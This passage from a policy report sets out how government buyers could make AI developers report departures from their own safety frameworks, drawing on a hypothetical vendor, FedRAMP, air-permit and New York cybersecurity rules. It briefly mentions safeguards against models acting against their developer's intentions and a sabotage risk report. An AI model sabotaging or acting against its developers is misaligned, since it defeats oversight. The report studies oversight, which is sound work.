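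Vendor A's three controls might be a release calendar with test dates, a launch tool that asks for a completed test, and approval from the head of evaluation. All three could exist even if a manager overrode the launch tool in March. A table showing that all three controls were implemented would then be accurate, although Vendor A broke its promise. A reviewer who tested how the controls worked in practice might find the override, and would learn more about its cause than from a failed grade. This takes more work and internal access, since reviewers can rarely test controls using only organisation charts and published documents.

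The third way is to grade the maturity of the company's processes, usually on five levels from "reactive" to "optimized". The usual target is the third level, at which a company has fully defined a process and carries it out consistently. Reviewers might disagree about whether following the process for five releases out of six counts as consistent. Homewood and colleagues think this approach probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, and they note that it can favour long-term process improvements over single fixes. The grade usefully measures how well a company is set up to keep its promises, but not whether it kept them.

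The rows of an adherence report should probably come from the framework's own wording, with controls added where that wording is too vague to test. This is close to the light-touch control framework that Homewood and colleagues suggest as a middle option. If a developer promises to have risks "sufficiently minimized" before release, it could list the safeguards it considers sufficient, and the tester could check whether each was running on release day. Whether those safeguards were enough would remain a question of adequacy.

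### Vendor A's register

Vendor A's framework contains 40 commitments. Two were not triggered during the year: one to halt development if a model reached the highest danger threshold, and one to alert the authorities if someone stole model weights. Vendor A met 36 of the other 38. The two it missed were the biological-risk tests and a promise to publish a change log within 30 days of revising the framework. It published the log 11 days late.

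The row for the biological-risk tests would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | "Complete biological-risk tests before every release" (framework version 2.1) |
| Owner | Head of biological evaluation |
| Evidence | Test log and release record |
| Test | Internal audit compared the dates for all six releases |
| Result | Five on time; one model released on 4 March, tests finished on 13 March, nine days late |
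| Status | Missed |
| Exception | None; the framework does not allow release before the tests finish |

The status is "missed" even though five releases were on time, because the promise covers every release. The result line still shows those five, so Vendor A gets credit for them.

A score would be much shorter, but it would hide which commitments a vendor missed. Vendor A met 36 of the 38 commitments that applied, or about 95%. It would have scored the same if it had finished the biological-risk tests on time and missed a minor deadline instead. A competitor that finished every safety test on time but missed four paperwork deadlines out of 38 would score about 89% and look worse.

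The developer can also change the score without changing its conduct, by splitting or merging rows. If Vendor A split its easier commitments into smaller ones and gained 20 more rows marked "met", it would score 56 out of 58, or 97%.

One remedy is to weight the commitments by importance, much as the US Defense Department deducts more points for more serious gaps when it scores contractors' cybersecurity. If the biological-risk tests counted for ten points and every other commitment for one, Vendor A would score 36 out of 47, or 77%. But there is no agreed basis for choosing ten over five or fifty, and a developer that picks the weights largely determines its own score. Even a fair weighted score would not show that a drop from one year to the next came from biological testing.

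Sorting the misses by length of delay would not help either. The change log was 11 days late and the tests only nine, so the less important failure would come first.

### What each format contains and leaves out

Developers could report the same year in several ways:

| Format | What Vendor A might submit | Cost to the developer | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | "We completed biological-risk testing for every model we released this year" | Low; mostly writing and legal review | Dates, and anything the writer chose not to mention |
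| Yes/no statement | "Vendor A did not fully comply with its framework" | Low to write, but a careful answer requires most of the work behind a register | Which commitments it missed and how badly |
| Register | 40 rows, including the one above | High; every row needs an owner, evidence and a test | Causes, unless a row explains them; promises that nobody extracted |
| Score | 95% | Low once a register exists | Which commitments it missed and how serious they were |
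| Machine-readable file | The register's fields in a fixed structure | High at first, for agreeing on the fields and building the system; lower afterwards | Context that does not fit a field |

The narrative sentence in the table is true, because Vendor A did complete the testing for every model, but a reader would naturally assume that it finished before each release. Narrative is the best format for explaining why something went wrong and what the company changed, but it works better as a note attached to a row than as a replacement for one.

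A yes/no statement requires a developer with one late change log to give the same answer as one that skipped its biological-risk tests. Developers would probably press for wording such as "complied in all material respects", which would let them answer yes and decide for themselves which failures matter.

A machine-readable file holds the same information as a register, but software can sort it. An agency with ten AI vendors could find every late pre-release test in seconds if all ten used the same fields. The format doesn't make the data more accurate, and a wrong date in a file may get less scrutiny than one on paper. Safety frameworks also differ in structure, and two vendors could use the same field for promises of very different strictness.

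How much of a register outsiders should see is a separate choice. Homewood and colleagues compare this choice with security certification in the technology industry, where companies advertise their certificates but share the underlying reports only under confidentiality agreements. As a middle course for AI developers, they suggest publishing the overall result and giving a summary privately to governments and large customers. An agency that received only the public part would again have only a yes/no statement.

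### FedRAMP as a working precedent

Federal agencies already receive regular compliance reports from cloud companies. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of cloud services that agencies use and requires certified companies to keep reporting. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) describes the traditional process, known as Rev5. Each month the company scans its operating systems, web applications and databases for known weaknesses, then sends agencies an updated list of weaknesses and its plans for fixing them.

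According to FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, companies had 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one. Weaknesses fixed after an assessment moved to a "Closed" tab, and an independent assessor checked them during the next annual assessment. A company that could not fix a weakness without breaking its product could ask the agency to approve an exception, but the weakness stayed on the open list even after approval.

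Vendor A could treat closed items the same way in its register. The company's tests are now complete, so it might argue that it has nothing left to report. Under a rule like FedRAMP's, it would move the row to a closed list and keep its dates.

Because the list has dates, agencies can base their responses on how long weaknesses have been open. The playbook suggests that five or more high-impact weaknesses older than 30 days should lead an agency to demand an account of the cause and remedy, and that five or more older than 60 days should lead to a formal corrective plan. It also forbids companies from combining several weaknesses into one entry, which would lower the count.

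FedRAMP is now replacing much of this process. In June 2026, after the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ordered agencies to prioritise fixes by risk, FedRAMP (2026) called the legacy monthly scanning process "insufficient". FedRAMP first released new rules on finding and reporting weaknesses for its faster certification route, FedRAMP 20x, and these become mandatory for all certified services on 7 December 2026. Companies that don't follow them by 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

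FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) keeps the monthly report in a new form. It requires a human-readable report at least once a month, covering all of the company's work to find and fix weaknesses. It also recommends a machine-readable history, refreshed every 14 days for Class C services and every seven days for Class D services. For most weaknesses, the company must supply up to 11 items, including when it detected the weakness, when it finished evaluating it, whether the fix is overdue and how the matter ended.

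Each weakness also gets a rating from N0 to N5 for the harm it could do to agencies, and the company has to report past ratings along with the current one. An adherence register would benefit from the same rule. If Vendor A rated its late tests as serious in April and minor in December, the agency would see both ratings and could ask what had changed. Companies must also label a weakness "accepted" if they have not fully dealt with it within 192 days of evaluating it, and explain why. A similar rule for adherence registers would prevent a developer that missed the same commitment year after year from continuing to call it a work in progress.

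FedRAMP's new rules leave more to the company's judgement than the old ones. The company decides whether attackers could realistically exploit a weakness and how much harm would follow, and FedRAMP now encourages it to group related weaknesses, which the playbook prohibited. Grouping makes sense for software, where scanners flag thousands of harmless items. It would be riskier in a safety register with 40 rows, since one row called "pre-release testing" could hide the biological-risk tests among a dozen others.

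Every three months, companies must also send agencies a broader summary, the Ongoing Certification Report. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires it to list changes to the service, planned changes, accepted weaknesses and any reportable security incidents "or an attestation that no such incidents occurred". The attestation lets agencies distinguish a period without incidents from an omission in the report. Companies must also publish the target date of their next report, so a missing one is easy to notice. New 20x certifications already require these reports, while companies with existing Rev5 certifications have until April 2027 to start, with a grace period until October.

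In November 2026 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, became the first company to earn a Class C certification through the full FedRAMP 20x process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Class C is closest to the old "moderate" level. An agency using a certified AI service will therefore receive detailed, dated reports on the security of the software around the model. But none of the eight items required in the quarterly report covers the developer's safety framework, so a certified Vendor A could file every report on time without mentioning its biological-risk tests.

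FedRAMP's method will transfer only partly. A scanner finds software weaknesses whether or not anyone at the company wants to find them, but it cannot determine whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized". Software could, however, check whether tests finished before a model's release if Vendor A's release system recorded both dates. Checks like this are worth automating first, even if they cover a minority of the 40 commitments.

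### How often to report

Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews that a company commissions when it chooses, reviews on a fixed schedule and reviews that follow an event such as a release. They suggest a review every 12 months even for companies that want a thorough approach, because more frequent reviews may not be worth the cost. Their advice concerns outside reviews, which cost more than a report the company writes itself.

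Annual reports would be slow for a buyer. If Vendor A published its register at the end of January, the agency would learn about the 4 March release 333 days later. A quarterly register, published on 30 April, would cut the delay to 57 days. Only a report issued with the release, with the row for biological-risk tests marked "not complete", could have reached the agency within the nine days.

Developers now release models often enough for this to matter. xAI, for example, released Grok 4.1 three months after publishing the framework that covered it. Frequent releases also increase the work of release reporting, and Homewood and colleagues warn that event-based reviews could delay launches and burden companies that have several models.

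Reporting takes less work if each release report covers only the commitments that the release affects. Suppose 12 of Vendor A's 40 commitments apply at release and the other 28 are continuing duties, such as protecting model weights. Six release reports and one annual report on the continuing duties would take 100 row entries a year. A full register every quarter would take 160 and would still arrive too late for most releases. If a year is too long to wait, the vendor could report on the continuing duties quarterly. A serious failure between reports would need its own notice.

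Release reports also make better use of what Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior", employees' habit of following the rules more carefully when they expect a check. That care may fade after an annual review. If a report accompanies every release, staff are most careful just before a new model reaches users.

Vendors on fixed schedules tend to report in the same week. FedRAMP advises companies to avoid the beginning, middle and end of each quarter so that agencies don't receive hundreds of reports at once. There are far fewer AI developers, but an agency may have only one or two people able to read their reports.

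The parties also have to agree on what counts as a release. If only a new model name triggers a report, a developer could ship an update as large as Google's Deep Think change without sending one. A contract could instead tie the report to the 30-day notice of material changes in the GSA clause. Vendor A would send its 12 release rows with that notice, mark any unfinished tests as pending, and update the rows on the day of release. The agency would then have known in early February that the biological-risk tests were pending, and on 4 March that they were still unfinished.

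## How departures from a framework are defined and disclosed

Even with a quarterly register, the agency would have learned about Vendor A's late biological-risk tests long after they ended. To act sooner, the agency needs a deviation notice, which reports a single deviation soon after the vendor finds it. The contract must then define "deviation", because a vendor that interprets its own framework loosely will find very few.

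### What counts as a deviation

A vendor deviates from its framework when it does not do what the version in force at the time requires, regardless of intent or harm. For example, a vendor that releases a model before the required tests end has deviated, whether the cause was a laboratory accident or commercial pressure, and even if the model later passes every test.

US air-pollution law uses a similar definition. Title V of the Clean Air Act requires large polluters to hold an operating permit listing the limits and duties that apply to them. For permits issued under the federal programme, eCFR's *§ 71.6 Permit content* defines a deviation as any situation in which equipment "fails to meet a permit term or condition", and adds that a deviation "is not always a violation". A company can therefore report the fact first and argue about the legal consequences later. An AI contract should allow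 the same, because Vendor A's lawyers will resist any notice that also admits a breach.

The air rule also counts each 24 hours of a continuing deviation as a separate deviation, so Vendor A's nine days would count as nine. That makes sense for a chimney, where every extra day adds pollution, but in a safety register it would make one late test look worse than eight different broken promises. A single entry with start and end dates holds the same information.

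### Hard cases

Vendor A promised to complete its tests before release and completed them afterwards, so the deviation began on release day. If the last test had finished on 3 March but nobody had analysed the results until 13 March, either date could count as completion. The later date seems right, because results cannot inform a release decision until someone has analysed them, but the vendor and the agency should agree on this in advance.

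Suppose instead that Vendor A finished testing on 25 February and then trained the model for another week before releasing it. The dates in the log would show no problem, but no one would have tested the version the agency received. Whether this is a deviation depends on the framework. Some developers leave a buffer between a test result and the danger threshold to allow for improvement after the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks vary in these buffers and in testing frequency, so the extra week might fall within one company's buffer but violate another company's framework. Where the framework doesn't address this, the safest rule is to count an untested version as a deviation unless someone recorded, before release, why the changes could not affect the result. The register would then need to identify the version tested as well as the date.

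Deviations are harder to show when a framework leaves a decision to the company's discretion. OpenAI's framework, in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, promises to publish test results for major deployments but lets the company redact or summarise them "where necessary". An agency might think OpenAI had removed too much, but it could hardly show a deviation, since OpenAI decides what is necessary. The agency can still check whether a decision was made, by the right person and on time. The same framework promises to document the decisions and reasoning of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results. If the group cleared a model and left no record, OpenAI would have deviated even if the decision was sound.

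If a framework allows waivers, one that the right officer signs before the release means there is no deviation. The air-permit rules show how to keep such an exception narrow. Under eCFR's *§ 70.6 Permit content*, which covers permits that states issue, a company that exceeds certain emission limits can plead an emergency. It has to prove, with signed logs from the time or other relevant evidence, that:

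- an emergency occurred, and the company can identify its cause;
- it was running the plant properly;
- it took all reasonable steps to limit the excess;
- it notified the authority within two working days.

Poor maintenance, careless operation and operator error do not qualify. Under a similar test, a launch date that the sales team had already announced would not qualify either.

Vendor A should report its waivers even when they are valid. If it granted six waivers for six releases, its promise to test before release would no longer have any effect, but its deviation count would still be zero.

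### When the framework itself changes

Editing a framework after a breach does not erase the breach, but edits made beforehand are a bigger problem. If Vendor A had rewritten its promise on 2 March to let tests finish two weeks after a release, its release on 4 March would not have been a deviation. The register would correctly list the commitment as "met", even though the agency had chosen the vendor when its framework still required tests to finish "before every release".

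Buyers can't count on developers to point out such edits. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares every public version of twelve developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they changed. It defines a "silent revision rate", the share of material changes to commitments that those accounts do not identify. The paper concludes that readers can identify too little from the public record, and that the gaps are not random. An agency that relies on a vendor's summary of its revisions will probably miss some that matter, though the omissions do not prove that anyone meant to hide a change.

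Every adherence report and deviation notice should name the framework version then in force. The periodic report should also show the old and new wording of each changed commitment side by side, with the date and reason for the change, and flag any release made within, say, 60 days of a change that affected that release. California's law gives a large developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework, so a developer could edit its framework on 2 March, release a model under the new wording on 4 March, and not publish that wording until 1 April.

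A polluter cannot rewrite its permit on its own. Under both sets of permit rules, telling the authority about a planned change or expected noncompliance "does not stay any permit condition". A contract could partly match this by making a weaker commitment take effect for the agency only 30 days after the vendor gives notice. Stricter commitments could take effect at once. This would answer most of the objection vendors will raise, which is that they need to revise their frameworks quickly when they discover new risks, although the two sides may disagree about which edits are stricter.

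### Which deviations need a notice, and how soon

The contract also needs a threshold for notices, since Vendor A's other miss, the late change log, can wait for the periodic report. The difficulty is agreeing on who decides whether a miss meets that threshold.

The federal air rule mostly takes this decision away from the company. If a hazardous pollutant exceeds its limit for more than an hour, the company must report it within 24 hours. For other regulated pollutants, it must report within 48 hours if the excess lasts more than two hours. The company must also send a signed written notice within ten working days, and it lists lesser deviations in a report every six months. Where states issue the permits, each authority defines "prompt" reporting according to the type and degree of deviation it expects.

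New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR Part 500, relies more on judgement. According to NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), a company must notify the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. It must also state each year whether it "materially complied" with the rule, but the section that requires this gives no test for what is material.

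Under the stricter wording that New York used until 2023, a company that had discovered any noncompliance could not certify for that year, however minor the gap or however quickly the company closed it, as JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains. This put companies that found gaps at a disadvantage to those that had not looked, which could still certify.

For AI models, a short schedule in the contract would work better than the word "material" alone:

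| Deviation | Vendor A's example | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Missed test, safeguard or security commitment for a model the agency uses | Biological-risk tests unfinished at release | Notice within 72 hours |
| The same, for a model the agency does not use | Late tests on a model sold only to consumers | Notice within ten working days |
| Any other deviation that could change the agency's decision to use the model | A departure that nobody foresaw when writing the contract | Notice within 72 hours |
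| Everything else | Change log 11 days late | Next periodic report |

The third row still asks the vendor to judge what matters to the agency, but it covers only the cases that the others miss.

Deadlines also differ in when they start. The federal air deadlines for hazardous pollutants run from the occurrence, while New York's 72 hours run from the company's determination that an incident occurred. New York's rule is fairer to a company that has to investigate, but it rewards slow investigation. Healthplex, a dental-benefits company, learned of a breach of an employee's email account in November 2021 and did not notify the department until April 2022, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. After a later case, Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) suggested that companies consider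 treating unexplained anomalies as possible incidents until they have ruled out an incident, so that they don't miss the deadline while diagnosing the cause.

If a release manager at Vendor A overrode the launch tool to meet the announced date, that manager knew about the deviation on 4 March, but the compliance office might not have "determined" anything until weeks later. GSA's data clause requires notice within 72 hours of the contractor's actual knowledge, which leaves room for the same argument about whose knowledge counts. A contract could settle this by starting the notice period when anyone responsible for the commitment knows of the deviation, or would have known after a routine check.

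### The contents of a notice

The air rule asks for the probable cause of a deviation and any corrective or preventive measures. "Probable" is a useful word, since a company that had to establish the cause beyond doubt would send its notice too late. A buyer of AI models needs more than this, because it also has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. Vendor A's notice, sent two days after the release, might read as follows:

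| Field | Vendor A's notice of 6 March |
|---|---|
| What the framework required | "Complete biological-risk tests before every release" (version 2.1, in force since the previous October; no change to this commitment since) |
| What happened | We released the model while two of its five biological-risk tests were still running |
| Started | 4 March, at release |
| Discovered | The release manager knew on 4 March; the head of biological evaluation found out on 5 March and told the compliance office |
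| Affected products | The new model, in the agency's chat service and programming interface; the previous model is not affected |
| Probable cause | The release manager overrode the launch tool's check to meet an announced date; we are still investigating who else knew |
| Interim measures | Stricter filtering of biology questions since 5 March; the agency can return to the previous model today at no charge |
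| Remaining risk | Three tests showed no result above our threshold. We do not know what the other two will show, and the filter may miss some requests |
| Fix and due date | Finish both tests by 13 March; by 31 March, require two people to approve any override |
| Next update | 13 March, or at once if a test exceeds the threshold |

With this notice, the programme office could have returned to the previous model for the last week of testing. The contracting officer could have asked about the cause and checked two due dates.

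The row for discovery has two dates because the gap between the start of a deviation and its discovery shows how well a vendor monitors itself. Taking four months to notice a missed test is a more serious problem than missing it. In the row on remaining risk, "we do not know" is more informative than "no evidence of harm", which lawyers will be tempted to write. Their wording would be true but useless, because two of the tests that might supply the evidence were still running.

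A first notice will often contain mistakes. New York requires companies to keep the department informed of material changes and new information after the first notice, and an AI contract should require the same of the vendor. In its update of 13 March, Vendor A would give the results of the last two tests and either close the deviation or explain why it remained open.

### What the two models require every year

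Under Title V of the Clean Air Act, companies report a deviation to the regulator more than once. According to the Federal Register (1997), the statute calls for prompt reports of deviations, monitoring results at least every six months and a compliance certification at least every year. The six-monthly report must clearly identify every deviation, including those the company has already reported.

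In the yearly certification, the company states for each permit term whether its compliance was continuous or intermittent and how it determined this, taking every deviation into account. Vendor A would report intermittent compliance with its promise to test before release and list the March release beside it. If Vendor A left an event out of one filing, the omission would be easier to notice because the other filings should include it.

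A responsible official signs these documents and certifies, under § 71.5(d) of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), that the contents are true, accurate and complete, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". Without the duty to inquire, an official could sign honestly while knowing nothing about the contents.

Banks and insurers already send New York's Department of Financial Services a signed compliance statement by 15 April each year. A company that certifies material compliance needs records sufficient to show it. A company that acknowledges noncompliance must list every section it did not materially comply with, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and either give a timeline for the remedy or confirm that it is finished. The filing due in April 2026 was the first to cover all of the amendments phased in since 2023, according to Cooley's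 *NYDFS Refresher Series*.

The acknowledgment improves on a form that allows only "yes", because a company can admit a failure and still meet its filing duty. But if Vendor A decided that the nine days were immaterial, it could certify under New York's rule without mentioning them. Someone would have to ask for the records behind the filing, which companies keep for five years, to find the problem. Under Title V, the air-permit rule, the company would have to list it. The Title V approach is better for a buyer, though New York's rule usefully requires companies to admit failure in writing and give a date for the remedy.

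### How complete the filings are

A filing can be complete only if someone monitored what it describes. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Substantial Changes Needed in Implementation and Oversight of Title V Permits* (2005) listed annual compliance certifications among five areas of concern that could hamper regulators and the public. The office reviewed permits in four states and found that many let an outsider determine compliance, but more than half of those had some insufficient monitoring requirements. Some New York permits required a company to monitor certain pollutants only once during the permit's term, or when the authority asked, so a company could certify compliance for years based on one measurement.

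Companies may behave worse when they know they aren't being monitored. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that in 2025 the EPA's watchdog examined sites that measure outdoor air only on certain days and found that nearly 36% had worse air when the monitors were off. The watchdog suggested that polluters may time their heaviest emissions for those days, because the EPA publishes the schedule. These monitors measure the surrounding air, so the finding is only indirect evidence about companies' own reports, but it suggests that an AI developer's yearly internal audit should not always examine the same month.

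The New York evidence comes from enforcement cases. Healthplex had certified compliance with the state's cybersecurity rule for years in which, the department alleged, it lacked a required policy on deleting old data. Steptoe lists the improper certifications as 2017 to 2021, while National Law Review lists 2018 to 2021. Healthplex paid $2 million and had to hire an outside auditor. Two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, paid $1.8 million. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* reports that First Unum had certified compliance although a configuration error let some users bypass multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way. After intruders took customers' data through online quotation forms, eight car insurers paid $19 million in total for violating the same rule (*Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*).

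In the Healthplex and First Unum cases, the false certifications came to light after security incidents. That is worrying, because most companies with similar gaps have presumably had no incident to expose them. The cases cannot show how common false filings are, since regulators investigate the companies that look worst. Neither programme's record is enough to estimate what share of deviations companies leave out.

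### Vendors that look harder find more

Suppose that Vendor A and a competitor each deviate five times in a year. Vendor A checks every release and finds four of them, while the competitor checks almost nothing and finds one. If the agency judges vendors by the number of deviations they report, the competitor appears four times as reliable, which gives Vendor A a reason to check less.

A similar problem arises with deviations that the vendor has already found. Let *r* be what it costs the vendor to report one, *p* the chance that the agency would otherwise discover it, and *h* the cost if the agency discovers that the vendor hid it. On cost alone, the vendor does better by reporting only when *r* is less than *p* × *h*. If reporting a deviation costs $100,000, being caught hiding one costs $1 million, and the agency discovers one in 20 hidden deviations, hiding costs $50,000 on average, half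 as much as reporting.

The agency can change any of these numbers. If it cuts the cost of a reported deviation to $20,000, reporting becomes cheaper than hiding. Audits or employee tips that raise the chance of discovery to 15% have the same effect, because they raise the average cost of hiding to $150,000.

A vendor that never checks for deviations has hidden nothing, and if the contract penalises only known deviations, it faces no penalty. The contract therefore has to penalise deviations that a reasonable check would have found, and require the vendor to keep the records needed for that check. The penalty for failing to find such a deviation should be at least as high as the penalty for reporting one late, because otherwise the vendor's lawyers will advise it not to check.

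### Credit, penalties and protected staff

New York's rule has a workable list of factors for reducing or increasing a penalty. The department must consider whether the company cooperated and acted in good faith, whether the violation was inadvertent or deliberate, whether it was isolated or part of a pattern, how long it lasted, and whether the company gave false or misleading information. Vendor A's notice of 6 March would help it on cooperation and timing. The override would count against the vendor because someone chose to skip the check.

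The size of a penalty also matters. Order Express, the company in that case, paid $250,000, which Data Protection Report calculated was about 3.3% of its revenue and probably more. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it. A contracting officer can have a larger effect by declining to extend a contract.

Employees can make deviations more likely to be discovered, and more cheaply than auditors can. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff may tell outside reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior managers, but also warn that employees may censor themselves in a review. The head of biological evaluation at Vendor A is most likely to know about the late tests and has the most to lose by annoying the release team. A contract could require the vendor to let staff report deviations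 directly to the agency's inspector general and forbid retaliation against those who do.

Federal contractors already have a duty to report on themselves. Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) clause 52.203-13, *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), requires a contractor to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes, including fraud and bribery, or of a civil False Claims Act violation, in connection with the award, performance or closeout of the contract. The contractor must write to the agency's inspector general and send a copy to the contracting officer. The disclosure must be "timely", but the clause doesn't set a number of days.

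Late tests alone would not trigger this clause. But if a manager at Vendor A had told the agency that all tests were complete so that it would pay an invoice, the company might have credible evidence of a false claim and would have to disclose it. The clause also requires an internal hotline and a system for detecting misconduct, but it exempts small businesses and contracts for commercial products and services from these two requirements. Agencies will probably buy many AI models as commercial services, so the requirements most likely to reveal a deviation will often not apply.

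Under Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.1003 Requirements*, the government can suspend or debar a contractor, which shuts it out of new federal contracts, if one of its principals knowingly fails to make a timely disclosure. This applies even when the disclosure clause is not in the contract. "Principal" covers officers and directors, as well as managers with primary responsibility for a business unit. In return for disclosure, the government agrees to protect information the company has marked as confidential, as far as the law permits. The clause does not promise a lower penalty.

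An agency could extend this approach to deviations from a safety framework by adding credit for early reports. A serious objection is that leniency excuses breaches. If releasing nine days early earned Vendor A $2 million in sales and a prompt notice reduced its penalty to $20,000, it would still profit from skipping the tests. Other vendors would notice, and those that waited for their test results would lose business.

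Limits on the credit can address much of this. The vendor should still pay back what it gained from the deviation. It should get no credit if it made a false statement, repeated the same deviation, or sent the notice after learning that someone else was about to reveal the problem. The deviation should stay in the register whatever the penalty, so that the next contracting officer can see it. The agency should also still be able to stop using the model, since Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies delay certain actions until they comply in key areas, and a buyer can reasonably do the same.

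Even with these limits, vendors will be punished too lightly for some deviations. That is probably acceptable for an honest mistake reported within three days, because without the report the agency would unknowingly be using the untested model. It is harder to accept for a deliberate override, but a vendor that expected full punishment might have written "scheduling error" where Vendor A named the override as the probable cause. The agency could give credit for the prompt notice and still insist that Vendor A stop letting the release manager override the check alone.

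## What AI developers have disclosed about their own departures

Vendor A notified the agency two days after the release and gave the cause of the deviation and dates for the fix. Real developers have usually taken longer and given less detail. Anthropic has published the fullest record of its own failures, so it appears in more cases than its competitors, but that doesn't show it breaks more promises.

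### Missed promises and disputed wording

In October 2024, a year after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. On the page where it logs changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the required three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing how well models work autonomously without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
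- Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
- In one risk area, it had not explicitly designed its tests to show the safety margin in the policy, a "6x scaling buffer".

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It did not name the models or give the dates of the tests, so customers could not tell whether the model they were using was affected. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) describes the first three shortfalls but not the missing margin. That omission is unfortunate, because the margin shows how much a model could improve before a test result stops being reassuring.

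Anthropic also changed the rule it had missed, extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may be a good reason, but a round of tests three days late under the old rule would have been almost three months early under the new one. A buyer comparing two years of reports would see a missed commitment become a met one, even if Anthropic tested no faster.

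An outsider pointed out another gap in a comment on the forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised a fuller list of its security measures for its third safety level, ASL-3, once the research organisation RAND had published a report on the subject. According to the comment, RAND published in late May 2024 but the list never appeared. Anthropic described its ASL-3 security plans in October but called the descriptions non-binding. A commitment register would have included an entry for the promised list.

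Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. Google defended the delay by saying the March version was experimental, which raised the question of what counts as a release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it made at the Seoul summit.

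Google's late model card broke a voluntary promise, if that promise covered "experimental" models, but it did not break a testing rule in the company's safety framework. A government customer could have seen for itself on the first day that the card was missing, but it could not have known whether Google was still running the tests or had finished them and not yet written them up.

In early 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously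 over long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so and was confident it had complied with the law.

Anthropic counted its replaced test tasks as a shortfall even though it thought the policy was ambiguous, while OpenAI relied on ambiguity to deny a breach. But Anthropic's admission in 2024 carried no legal penalty, whereas OpenAI faced up to $1 million per violation in 2026. Developers may admit fewer doubtful cases now that an admission can be used against them. A buyer can reduce these disputes by requiring the vendor to put its interpretation of any unclear commitment in writing before the release that depends on it.

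### How Anthropic reports departures now

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0. This version introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models. In version 3.4 (2026), the company describes the roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" but says it will publicly grade itself against them. In April, it reported that it had met two of the goals.

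Missing such a goal is not a breach. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic responds that one company cannot keep the risk from the whole industry low, and that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies might set the pace. That response addresses whether the old commitments were wise, but a buyer that had chosen Anthropic because of them would still want to know that they had been dropped.

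Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must review "noteworthy cases" in which the company's safeguards differed from how it had previously described them, including temporary changes. This comes close to a periodic adherence report, although Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy and compares its conduct with its last report as well as its policy.

Anthropic's reporting schedule can leave a long gap between a departure and its disclosure. The August 2026 report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July, the earliest cut-off the policy allows. If Anthropic departed from a safeguard on 16 July and published its next report at the six-month limit, readers might not learn about it until 14 February 2027, 213 days later. The policy also requires extra publications between reports for a much more capable model, but not for a deviation.

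Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches anonymously, and the company updates its board on those reports every quarter. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board, and it "may" tell the public. The policy doesn't require it to tell customers.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve each Risk Report before sending it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The two officers decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, but the policy does not require them to certify that Anthropic followed its commitments or that the facts in the report are complete.

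Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review leaves out "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer would notice if a Risk Report were two months late but might never examine whether a safeguard was working.

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A departure from the policy may therefore not be a departure from the document that California enforces. A contract that requires adherence to "the vendor's safety framework" should name the document it means.

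Publishing the reasoning behind a decision can make up for some of this flexibility. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised sabotage risk reports for all later models that clearly exceeded it. Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after deciding that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and acknowledged that the decision was more subjective than it would like. The report publicly fulfilled Anthropic's promise and was more informative than an entry of "not triggered" alone.

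### Eleven months without filters

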